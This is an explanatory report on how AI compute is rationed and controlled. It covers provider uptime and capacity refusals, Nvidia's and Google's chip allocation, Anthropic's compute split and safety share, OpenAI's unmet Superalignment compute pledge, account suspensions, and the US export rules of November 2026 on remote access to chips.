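Anthropic's API was up 98.95 per cent of the time in the 90 days to 8 April 2026, so it was down for almost 23 hours. Software companies typically promise their customers 99.99 per cent, which would have meant 13 minutes of downtime.

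In its 2025 terms for EC2, its service for renting computers by the hour, Amazon promised 99.99 per cent monthly uptime in each region. If uptime fell below that level, customers could claim a credit of 10 per cent of the affected charges, rising to 30 per cent if it fell below 99 per cent and 100 per cent if it fell below 95 per cent. They had to request the credit, which was their only remedy under the terms. At 98.95 per cent uptime, a customer with $10,000 in affected charges could have claimed $3,000, however much business it had lost during the outage.

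Buyers of AI models often had weaker promises or none. OpenAI promised Scale Tier customers 99.9 per cent uptime in 2025, and Anthropic set a target of 99.5 per cent for its Priority Tier. Anthropic's actual uptime in early 2026 was below both figures. Uptime promises also give customers little protection from rationing. Suppliers generally do not count a request as failed when they reject it for exceeding the customer's limit, so they can report full uptime while many users are waiting for their allowance to refill.

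### Products closed and orders refused

OpenAI closed Sora, its video-generation app, partly to free compute for coding and business products built on a new model. The app and website were to go offline on 26 April 2026 and the API in September, so software firms that had built on Sora got about five months longer than the public to find a replacement. Developers' use of OpenAI's models had risen from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in late March. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the company was making "very tough trades" about what not to pursue.

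Large customers can also be refused. In March 2026 Google told Meta that it could not supply all the Gemini capacity Meta wanted to buy, according to AI Central. Meta had been using Gemini to moderate content and detect scams because it did these jobs better than Meta's own Llama models. The shortfall disrupted several internal projects, and Meta told employees to save tokens. Meta later moved moderation and safety work to its own model, Muse Spark. Google was short of capacity itself and was paying SpaceX $920 million a month to use 110,000 Nvidia chips.

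Meta had asked for capacity that Google had not yet agreed to provide, so on this account Google broke no promise and owed no credit. Google has not explained how it decided which customers' requests to cut. Meta is a rival as well as a customer, but outsiders could not easily tell whether Google was short of capacity or wanted to hold back a rival. Meta made the same kind of choice as a supplier when it considered providing chips to Anthropic in 2026 and decided against it for the time being.

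### Nvidia's choice of customers

Nvidia has not published a rule for dividing its chips among buyers. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* reports that Jensen Huang, its chief executive, has always closely watched how many go to each cloud company. Nvidia also faces rationing. AI Central notes that TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, had sold all its capacity for a vital packaging step until the end of 2026.

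Some of Nvidia's largest customers behave as though its goodwill matters. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon and Google tip off Jensen Huang* relays a 2025 report that both companies warn Huang before announcing their own new chips. According to unnamed sources, they don't want to surprise the person who controls so much of their supply. This suggests that they fear losing chips, but it doesn't show that Nvidia has ever punished a customer by withholding them.

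Nvidia's sales figures are consistent with a policy of building up smaller clouds as a counterweight to Amazon and Google, but they are limited evidence of one. In the quarter to October 2026, its data-centre sales to the largest cloud operators rose by 71 per cent from a year earlier, while sales to all other data-centre customers rose by 195 per cent. But Libnanews' *Nvidia: Who buys its data centre equipment?* (2026) points out that the faster-growing group also includes manufacturers and other businesses, and that sales to the largest operators grew slightly faster than the rest in the latest quarter.

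Nvidia's financial support gives it more visible influence. Its conditional commitments to neoclouds, the smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, total up to $32 billion, and its guarantees of all kinds total $118 billion (Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’*). Kress said Nvidia would be "disciplined and selective". If a neocloud cannot borrow without Nvidia's guarantee, Nvidia's choice largely determines whether it gets chips. Daniel Newman, an analyst, sees the support as Nvidia's biggest sustained bet on clouds that will not design competing chips.

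Nvidia may also influence whom its customers serve. In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia's sales staff had told cloud companies to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese customers under new contracts. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026), the instruction was verbal and applied worldwide. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it. If the report is right, a cloud company would have to track its customers' nationality to comply. Nvidia could enforce the rule without a penalty clause by supplying fewer chips next time.

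Huang has personally held much of this discretion. When he resigned in the autumn of 2026, investors worried that Nvidia would support fewer neoclouds. The board brought him back on 22 November.

### How Google divides chips among its researchers

Google makes its own AI chips, called TPUs, but still cannot meet its researchers' demand for them. The researchers compete with the search business and with cloud customers who pay for access. Oren Etzioni, a veteran AI researcher, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (2026) that "every TPU has three suitors". Google says it uses a "rigorous, ongoing process" to balance current customers' needs against long-term research. Chief executive Sundar Pichai has said that leaders make sure Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, has what it needs to build frontier models.

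An earlier system gave individual researchers more say. At Google Brain, one of the two laboratories Google merged in 2023, each researcher received credits to spend on chips, whose price rose and fell with demand. Colleagues pooled their credits and used those of anyone who was asleep or on holiday. Researchers could pursue an unfashionable idea if they were willing to spend their own credits on it. The system suited many small experiments better than the very large training runs Google came to need after ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

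Google still keeps a pool of compute for individual projects, but it shrinks when a large model is in training. Andrew Dai, a former Google researcher, said a big training run in 2024 led the company to pause some projects for about three months, and some people abandoned their work. Researchers now tend to propose short projects that could improve the next version of Gemini, because managers are more likely to approve them. Dai wanted to work on how models understand images, but he concluded he would not get enough compute and left to found a startup. Most of these accounts come from people who left, and researchers who got the chips they wanted had less reason to speak to a reporter.

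Even senior researchers can lose compute to other projects in their company. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He co-led the development of Gemini. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams in a note that Google had cut the team's allocation in favour of another project, and shortly afterwards he left for OpenAI. The timing suggests that compute played a part, but in his public announcement he said only that he looked forward to working with his new colleagues, according to Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator*. Google thanked him and did not discuss the allocation.

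Senior executives can also intervene in the formal process. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, sometimes moves compute to projects he considers important, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to the reporters who described Shazeer's note. Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind until August 2026, was reportedly frustrated by how little compute went to long-term research. If even the head of the laboratory could not get the balance he wanted, the process is probably more a negotiation among executives than a set of rules.

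### Anthropic's shared pool

Anthropic's prospectus describes compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how the company divides it. The accounts do give a rough idea of the result. Tom's Hardware calculated the split for the first half of 2026 from Anthropic's costs:

| Use | Estimated cost | Share of compute spending |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | Up to $2.38 billion | At most 27% |
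| Free access to Claude | Up to $640 million | At most 7% |
| Training, research and internal use | At least $5.93 billion | At least 66% |

A year earlier, serving paying customers had taken up to 44 per cent. That maximum fell while, by Anthropic's account, customers wanted more compute than it had. Anthropic was spending about two-thirds of its compute budget on research, training and internal work when it introduced its peak-hour limits. The limits resulted from both a real shortage and Anthropic's decision about who should bear it.

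Keeping that compute in research probably cost Anthropic revenue in the short term, because it earned almost $7 for each dollar it spent on serving customers. But Anthropic says in its prospectus that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it must keep releasing them to stay competitive. Limiting customers' usage now may therefore free compute for a model that keeps them as customers later. These shares measure spending, not chip-hours, and some training chips might have been hard to switch to serving customers at short notice.

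### Promises to reserve compute for safety research

Anthropic tells investors that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. A laboratory could protect safety research by reserving a fixed share of its compute, as OpenAI promised to do in July 2023. OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and said that over a four-year period it would give this work a fifth of the compute it had secured so far.

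The promise allows several readings. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, drew on half a dozen people familiar with the team, one of whom said that OpenAI never settled how to calculate the figure. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023. The three readings that Kahn's source mentioned would give the team very different amounts:

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
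|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Most of it at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

Under every interpretation, the promise also covered only compute that OpenAI had already secured. If OpenAI's total supply later grew tenfold, the promised 20 per cent would amount to 2 per cent of the new total.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after ten months. Kahn's sources agreed that it had never received close to 20 per cent of the compute secured by July 2023. It got a much smaller amount through the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a later New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent. Jan Leike,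 who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he resigned that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. It could have argued that most of the compute was due in the fourth year, but that was hard to defend after it had disbanded the team.

Nobody outside OpenAI had an obvious way to enforce the pledge, because it was a public announcement and there was no counterparty who could sue for breach of contract. The team's members could complain to the executives who were refusing their requests. The board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI had the authority to enforce the pledge, and Sutskever was on the board until he lost his seat after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. Most of Kahn's sources said the team's access to compute got worse after that, while one said it had been poor from the start. In either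 case, the team had depended on Sutskever's standing within the company.

No leading laboratory has publicly committed to a binding share of compute for safety since then, but Anthropic has begun to publish the share it uses. In the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, safety received about 6 per cent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12 per cent of the compute used for AI-driven research (Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*). Research took about two-thirds of spending in the first half of the year. If it took the same share of Anthropic's compute that week, safety received roughly 4 per cent of the total.

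Anthropic considers these figures conservative. When compute advanced safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work, according to the Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. Anthropic also acknowledges that compute figures understate research that relies mainly on people's time. But the company chose the week and decided what counted as safety. It plans to let outside evaluators monitor such measurements, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Evaluators could catch a misleading figure, but Anthropic has made no promise that it would break if safety's share fell to 3 per cent. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a fuller public record of how laboratories use their chips.

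### Suspension for breaking the rules of use

Suppliers can also withdraw capacity because of what a customer does with it. The acceptable-use rules in their standard terms typically forbid crimes, cyberattacks and certain kinds of surveillance. Amazon's 2025 customer agreement let it suspend an account immediately on giving notice if it determined that the customer had broken the terms or posed a security risk. The customer still owed fees that built up during the suspension.

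Microsoft enforced its terms against a military customer in 2025. On 6 August, The Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft, whose terms prohibit the mass surveillance of civilians, hired a law firm to investigate. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

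Smith said Microsoft had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's data. The records included evidence of how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and which AI services it used. A cloud company that respects its customers' privacy can see how much they use more easily than what they use it for, so it may need journalists or employees to tell it about a breach of its terms. An earlier Microsoft review, published in May, had found no evidence that the ministry had broken the company's terms.

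The suspension was narrow, and Microsoft continued to provide the ministry with other services, including cybersecurity. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the August article, and that intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon. Microsoft could cut off access only to its own machines, so a customer with money could continue elsewhere if another supplier was willing.

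Many customers who breach a provider's terms are not suspended promptly. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were violating its terms, probably including other laboratories that trained models on Claude's answers. That share of the $33 billion it earned in the first nine months is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Some of these customers were no doubt hard to identify at the time, but they all used scarce compute while customers who followed the rules were hitting their limits.

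### What appeal does a customer have?

A customer's options depend on what the supplier has refused. A customer who reaches a rate limit can ask for a higher one or buy a more expensive plan, but ordinary terms give no right to either. After an outage, a customer whose contract promises uptime can claim a credit. A customer with a suspended account can usually ask for a review, and both OpenAI and Anthropic provide forms for this. The supplier reviews its own decision, usually without a deadline, and the account may stay closed in the meantime.

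The EU's Digital Services Act adds a limited protection. Hosting companies, which include many clouds, must give a customer specific reasons when they suspend its service over illegal content or content that breaks their terms. Only online platforms, which spread their users' content to the public, must also run an internal complaints system. Neither duty applies when a startup loses its chips because of a late payment or a general shortage.

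Courts are slow, and cloud contracts commonly limit what a customer can recover after winning a case. Amazon's 2025 agreement capped its liability at what the customer had paid for the affected service in the previous twelve months. Large customers can negotiate better terms before they sign, including a named contact, a period for fixing a breach and a right to take their data with them.

Most customers therefore rely on the threat of leaving. Retool, a software company, preferred Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model for its agent but switched to OpenAI's because of Anthropic's outages in early 2026. It could switch because OpenAI had capacity to sell and a model that could do the job. Researchers have put the same pressure on their employers. When Anna Goldie was preparing to leave Google, it offered her more compute to stay. She left anyway and, after raising $335 million, found about as much compute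 for her new company, Ricursive Intelligence.

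## Which users may governments shut out, and how?

A developer that one supplier turns away can usually try another. An export control removes that option because it binds every supplier of the controlled chips, including those willing to sell. American controls matter most because American companies design the leading accelerators. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

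A company that wants to send a controlled chip to certain countries or customers must apply to BIS for a licence. BIS can grant it, refuse it or attach conditions. Until recently, BIS mainly decided where a physical chip could go. On 19 November 2026 it published an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which also restricts who may use a chip remotely from another country.

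### Places and owners

Most leading accelerators come from factories in Taiwan, and many never enter the United States. BIS claims authority over them through its foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign-made chips that depend on American technology or tools. The November rule keeps this claim, and a chip remains under US control after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server, according to a summary in the National Law Review (2026).

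BIS sorts countries into groups, including Country Group D:5, which contains more than twenty countries under a US arms embargo, among them China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS also requires chip licences for countries in groups that raise national-security or missile concerns, unless they also belong to a favoured group. Group membership changes with diplomacy. The State Department took Cambodia off its embargo list in November 2025, and BIS removed it from D:5 a few months later.

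Since November 2023 the controls have depended on where a customer's owner is based as well as where the chips are sent. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that a company needs a licence to supply any customer that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. A Shanghai company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore counts as Chinese. But until November 2026 the Shanghai company could often rent chips in Singapore that someone else owned. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal described a Shanghai startup that had arranged to use about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in a data centre in Jakarta, apparently without breaking any rule.

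### How BIS measures a chip

BIS compares chips by their total processing performance (TPP), which combines speed with numerical precision:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length

The multiply-and-add is the calculation that AI models repeat most often. The formula includes a 2 because each one counts as two operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits used for each number. Chip makers' published speeds already count both operations, so the score is the published speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Its score on 8-bit numbers is the same because it processes them twice as fast. The Blackwell B200 performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second and scores 36,000.

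Aggregate TPP is the sum of the scores of all the chips in a group. The November rule applies to data centres that give the restricted companies access to more than 12 million:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s

If the startup that needed 120 GPUs for two months had used H100s, its total would have been about 1.9 million TPP, far below this limit. SpaceX's block of 50,000 H200s comes to about 790 million TPP, roughly 66 times the limit.

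The limit is low by the standards of frontier training. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, though they could still train a smaller model, adapt an existing one or serve many customers. TPP also measures speed rather than total use. According to published summaries of the rule, a Chinese company that rented 1,000 H100s for a day would exceed the limit, but one that rented 700 for a year would not, even though it would get about 250 times as many chip-hours. TPP also excludes memory, so the H200 has the same score as the H100 even though it runs large models faster because it can hold and move more data.

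### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to ration chips by country through the AI Diffusion Rule, formally BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and put every country in one of three tiers.

The top tier consisted of the United States' closest partners, whose companies could get chips with few restrictions. Export Compliance Daily lists eighteen of them, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the European Union. The bottom tier consisted of the D:5 countries and Macau, for which BIS would normally refuse a licence. All other countries were in the middle tier and faced a cap. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts the cap at 790 million TPP per country,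 or about 50,000 high-end GPUs, and a government could double it by reaching an agreement with Washington. SpaceX's H200 block alone would have used up a middle-tier country's basic cap.

An exception allowed small orders without a licence, up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each recipient outside the D:5 countries, subject to conditions. Large operators could also apply for approval as trusted data-centre companies, which required security measures and limits on where they placed their chips.

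| Limit | Aggregate TPP | In H100s | In B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access for restricted companies without a licence, November 2026 rule | 12 million | 760 | 333 |
| Small-order exception, Diffusion Rule | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 750 |
| Basic cap for a middle-tier country, Diffusion Rule | 790 million | 50,000 | 22,000 |

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would repeal the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the older controls on China, most of the Middle East and Chinese-owned companies elsewhere stayed in force. BIS also said that if a data centre trained models for companies based in China, its chip suppliers should treat this as a warning sign of possible military use.

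The Diffusion Rule then remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. In February 2026, the law firm Morgan Lewis advised companies not to rely on non-enforcement for long-term planning, since the current or a later administration could reverse it (*Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects*, 2026). The firm also observed that the government was already imposing similar security and customer checks through deals with individual countries. The November rule repealed the tiers and caps, along with a control on the weights of advanced models (the numbers a model learns in training).

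Under the Diffusion Rule, a hospital in Poland would have competed with other Polish buyers for a national quota, and a cloud company in India with other Indian buyers. The repeal removed these quotas, but data centres in both countries must find out who owns their large customers.

### What triggers the November rule

An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to the restricted companies. These are the companies that BIS already barred from buying chips without a licence. The limit applies wherever the data centre is, whether in Germany or Indonesia.

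BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres, meaning sites that share resources or workloads as a single pool, so operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's chips among them. If a Chinese company rented 600 H100s at one site and 400 at another linked to it, its total would be 15.8 million TPP.

It is less clear whether BIS combines the computing power used by separate customers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the count covers the access that restricted companies receive at the site, which suggests a combined total. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes access for one company and advises operators to keep a total for each customer group. If two unrelated Chinese tenants had 500 H100s each, each would have 7.9 million TPP and together they would have 15.8 million,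 so whether the operator needs a licence depends on which method BIS uses.

A data centre operator may also need a licence when its direct customer is an intermediary, such as a Malaysian developer that trains models for a Chinese company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's explanation that providing access "for" a restricted company includes serving a customer that trains models for it, helps to train them or provides models to it. Operators may therefore have to ask about their customers' customers, which many cloud providers have never done.

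### Who has to check, and what they must ask

The rule relies on a know-your-customer check at each step in the supply chain. A chip seller must be able to show that the foreign data centre screens its customers, including for direct and indirect ownership or control by people in restricted countries. If the data centre does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

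This gives the seller a strong reason to refuse a secretive customer, and it means chip makers and server companies do much of the screening before BIS sees an application. Katten recommends that data-centre owners' contracts ban resale to restricted companies and reserve rights to audit, suspend and terminate. A government rule about Chinese companies may therefore appear as an ownership clause in a European startup's cloud contract.

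The duties continue after delivery. If a data centre with no restricted customers later gives a restricted customer more than 12 million TPP, BIS treats this as an in-country transfer, which needs permission even if the chips have not moved. WilmerHale notes that this requirement binds whoever possesses the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it, and that it also covers data centres American companies run abroad. Sellers that ship without a licence must warn the recipient about the requirement.

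Operators that already served restricted companies above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that continue without one face future export restrictions that could leave them unable to buy new chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS will consider applications case by case, so an operator that applies in December cannot tell a tenant whether the lease will last through the winter. A later section covers who bears that risk.

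### Recommendations are exempt

Data centres do not need a licence to provide compute solely for a commercial recommender system, which ranks products and content or suggests them to users, but the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. Chinese-owned shopping and video apps with customers abroad are the obvious beneficiaries, since they use large numbers of chips to decide what to show people.

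The exemption covers only systems designed and used solely for recommendations. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that such a system may not incorporate a model capable of generating new content. A company that also ran a chatbot on the same chips would not qualify. Katten found that the rule exempts operators serving recommender systems, but BIS's introduction to the rule gives them 90 days before they need a licence. The firm advises operators to confirm with BIS that the exemption is available before relying on it.

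### Controls on chip factories

A Chinese company that can neither buy nor rent American chips might design its own and have them made abroad, but the November rule makes this harder too. BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are data-centre accelerators unless the factory or packaging company can show otherwise, and it has now removed some of the ways to do so. If a chip falls under the strictest control and its designer is neither approved nor authorised, the manufacturer needs a licence to ship it anywhere in the world.

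This can affect companies with no connection to China. Holland & Knight points out that Israeli designers cannot qualify for authorised status because of where they are based. Unless BIS has approved them individually, they face immediate disruption.

### Five new countries and the UAE

The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips will be used for. BIS considers chips sent to these countries more likely than most to be diverted to prohibited users. It will judge applications case by case, partly on how well each country enforces its own export controls and works with BIS. It may also add countries to the list.

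Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from the licence requirement if the exporter files monthly reports that include the buyer, the type and number of chips, and their total processing performance (TPP). Amazon can therefore expand a data centre in Malaysia without waiting for a licence, but a Malaysian cloud company cannot. Both remain subject to the 12-million limit on serving Chinese companies. The exemption may reduce diversion if American companies keep better track of their chips, but it also gives them an advantage over local competitors when chips are scarce.

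The United Arab Emirates (UAE) negotiated its own terms. In July 2026, Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moved the country into a favoured group for many kinds of export. For advanced chips, however, BIS kept the licence requirement and waived it only for approved recipients. These are:

- UAE government agencies, but not state-owned companies or contractors
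- the Emirati AI companies G42 and Core42, until 6 April 2027
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

If G42 and Core42 have not become American companies by the April date, they must apply to keep their status. Other companies can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. Anthropic was not on the list in July. BIS also promised to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, one of OpenAI's partners in Stargate.

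The November rule continues this arrangement, partly on commercial grounds. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) records that the UAE reaffirmed a commitment to match its own projects with investment in American AI infrastructure. A country with less money to invest would find it hard to get the same terms.

### Can BIS regulate remote access?

For years BIS told cloud companies that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider did not send the user any goods, software or technology. WilmerHale quotes this advice and contrasts it with the new rule, which requires permission for certain computing services.

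The Remote Access Security Act is meant to settle the question by extending export controls to remote use of controlled technology. The House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026, as Li reported in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* links the bill to a perceived gap in BIS's powers. BIS had supported the bill, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the agency thought it needed new authority. The Senate has not passed it, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

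BIS has a reasonable answer for new shipments, because an export rule can depend on what the buyer will do with the goods, and a data centre's plan to serve a Chinese company is one such use. BIS can block the chips' export on that basis without claiming power over computing services in general. An agency may also support a bill to remove doubt without conceding that it lacks the power.

Chips that were abroad before the rule existed are a harder case. BIS's regulations define an in-country transfer to include a change in an item's use or user, so a new Chinese tenant might count. But the chips stay in the same rack, under the same owner, and do the same kind of computation. Calling this a transfer comes close to regulating the service that BIS once said it did not regulate. WilmerHale found that the rule does not specify which existing prohibition the 90-day licences would lift. The rule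 also does not define the "significant" computing power that requires such a licence, though BIS appears to mean the 12-million limit.

BIS has also interpreted an older rule broadly. Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips "for" a company based in a restricted country. BIS now says this always included chips for a data centre where such a company is the main remote user, with more than 50 per cent of the computing capacity. It has invited companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves. Some may have relied on the earlier advice about computing services, and must now decide whether to report conduct they thought was legal.

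The wording may also explain why Nvidia reportedly told cloud companies to limit Chinese customers to 49 per cent of their services. A company that complied would stay just below BIS's 50 per cent line but could still far exceed the new limit, since 49 per cent of a 10,000-chip H100 cluster is about 77 million TPP.

BIS announced the rule days after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia amid a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy linked to Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer. Lawyers had long expected a rule, and the House had voted on remote access ten months earlier, but the scandal may have hastened publication. BIS also stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, which WilmerHale reads as evidence that the government was divided over whether to issue it.

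### Selling chips to China

While restricting remote access, the government also allowed some direct sales to China. Until January 2026, BIS normally refused licences for advanced AI chips bound for China or Macau. It now considers applications for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits this review to chips below 21,000 in total processing performance (TPP), and also limits their memory speed. The H200 has a TPP of 15,800. BIS still presumes that it will refuse licences for more powerful chips, such as the B200, which has a TPP of 36,000.

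An applicant must show that the sale will not reduce the production capacity available to American customers. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, including those who would use the chips remotely. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the product. Shipments to China of each product, such as the H200, may not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States.

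The US government also takes a share, which President Trump put at 25 per cent when he announced the policy in December 2025. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the administration collects the money when the chips enter the United States for testing. Morgan Lewis, in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), notes that the administration raised tariffs on chips in the same performance range alongside the new policy. At the 25 per cent rate set in January 2026, a $100 million shipment from Taiwan to China through an American laboratory would incur $25 million in tariffs. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their Chinese revenue from weaker chips. Critics of both arrangements objected that a security control should not depend on a payment, because paying the government does not make a chip less dangerous.

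BIS defended the January policy on different grounds, with its head, Jeffrey Kessler, saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The usual reasoning is that Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's chips and software remain dependent on them, while developers who cannot get Nvidia's products help Huawei and other Chinese chip makers improve.

This policy fits awkwardly with the remote-access rule. A Chinese company may be able to buy thousands of H200s and install them in China, where the United States has little power over them. If it wants to rent 1,000 of the same chips in Thailand, where the operator could cut off its access at any time, the operator needs a licence too. The combination makes more sense for Blackwell chips, which BIS normally will not license for China but which Chinese companies could previously rent abroad. The new limit treats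 both generations the same, except that fewer Blackwell chips are needed to reach it.

China's government can also block chip sales that the United States has licensed. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told the country's largest technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

### Smuggling and enforcement

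Estimates of chip smuggling vary widely because successful smugglers leave few records. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips were all H100s, their combined performance would be 2.2 billion TPP, nearly three times the cap that the Diffusion Rule would have set for a middle-tier country. The width of the range matters more than its midpoint, because smuggling would be a minor problem at the low end but would defeat much of the purpose of the controls at the high end.

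Prosecutors have uncovered only a fraction of the central estimate of 140,000 chips. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At about $30,000 a chip, that is some 5,300 chips, or 4 per cent of the estimate.

BIS's largest recent penalties concern other products:

| Company | Penalty | What it exported |
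|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials, February 2026 | About $252 million | Chip-making machines, sent to China through South Korea |
| Cadence, July 2025 | $95 million, plus $45 million in forfeitures to the Justice Department | Chip-design tools, for Chinese organisations linked to military supercomputers |
| Bosch, June 2026 | About $36 million | Sensors and car software, for Huawei |

Applied Materials paid a penalty of twice the value of the goods, the legal maximum according to BIS. If BIS caught one illegal sale in four and always imposed that maximum, the average penalty per illegal sale would be half the value of the goods. That should deter an established manufacturer, which also risks prosecution and the loss of its export rights. It is less likely to deter a shell company that can charge a large premium for scarce chips and dissolve before BIS finds it. Enforcement is also slow. Applied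 Materials made its illegal shipments in 2021 and 2022 and settled in 2026. Over that time, a smuggled accelerator would have done most of its useful work.

Bosch reported itself, and the companies in these cases had compliance departments, employees who could be questioned and assets that BIS could reach. A foreign data centre that hides its customers' owners may have none of these, so BIS depends heavily on the threat of cutting off the data centre's future supply. It can put foreign companies on its Entity List, which bars suppliers from sending them controlled goods without a licence. In 2025 BIS extended those restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026), it has suspended the extension, so listed companies can easily get round the list by buying through unlisted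 subsidiaries until at least January 2027. The chip controls still apply their own test, which is based on where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters.

Remote access is in some ways easier to hide than a warehouse full of servers, because a customer can conceal its owner behind a chain of companies and computing time does not pass through customs. In other ways it is harder to hide, because the chips stay in a known building, the operator meters their use, and someone pays a large bill every month. The monthly reports on shipments to American-owned sites in the five new countries will show BIS where some of the hardware is. Chips that report their own location, discussed in a later section, could help verify those reports but would not reveal who is renting the chips.

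### Who gains and who loses

BIS argues that the new rule is needed because renting chips undermined the controls on buying them. A Chinese laboratory can train a model in Malaysia and copy the finished weights to China in hours, and the model will work as well as if it had been trained in Shanghai. If chip controls are meant to slow the development of Chinese military or frontier AI, there is little reason to block chip shipments to China but let Chinese laboratories train models on the same chips abroad.

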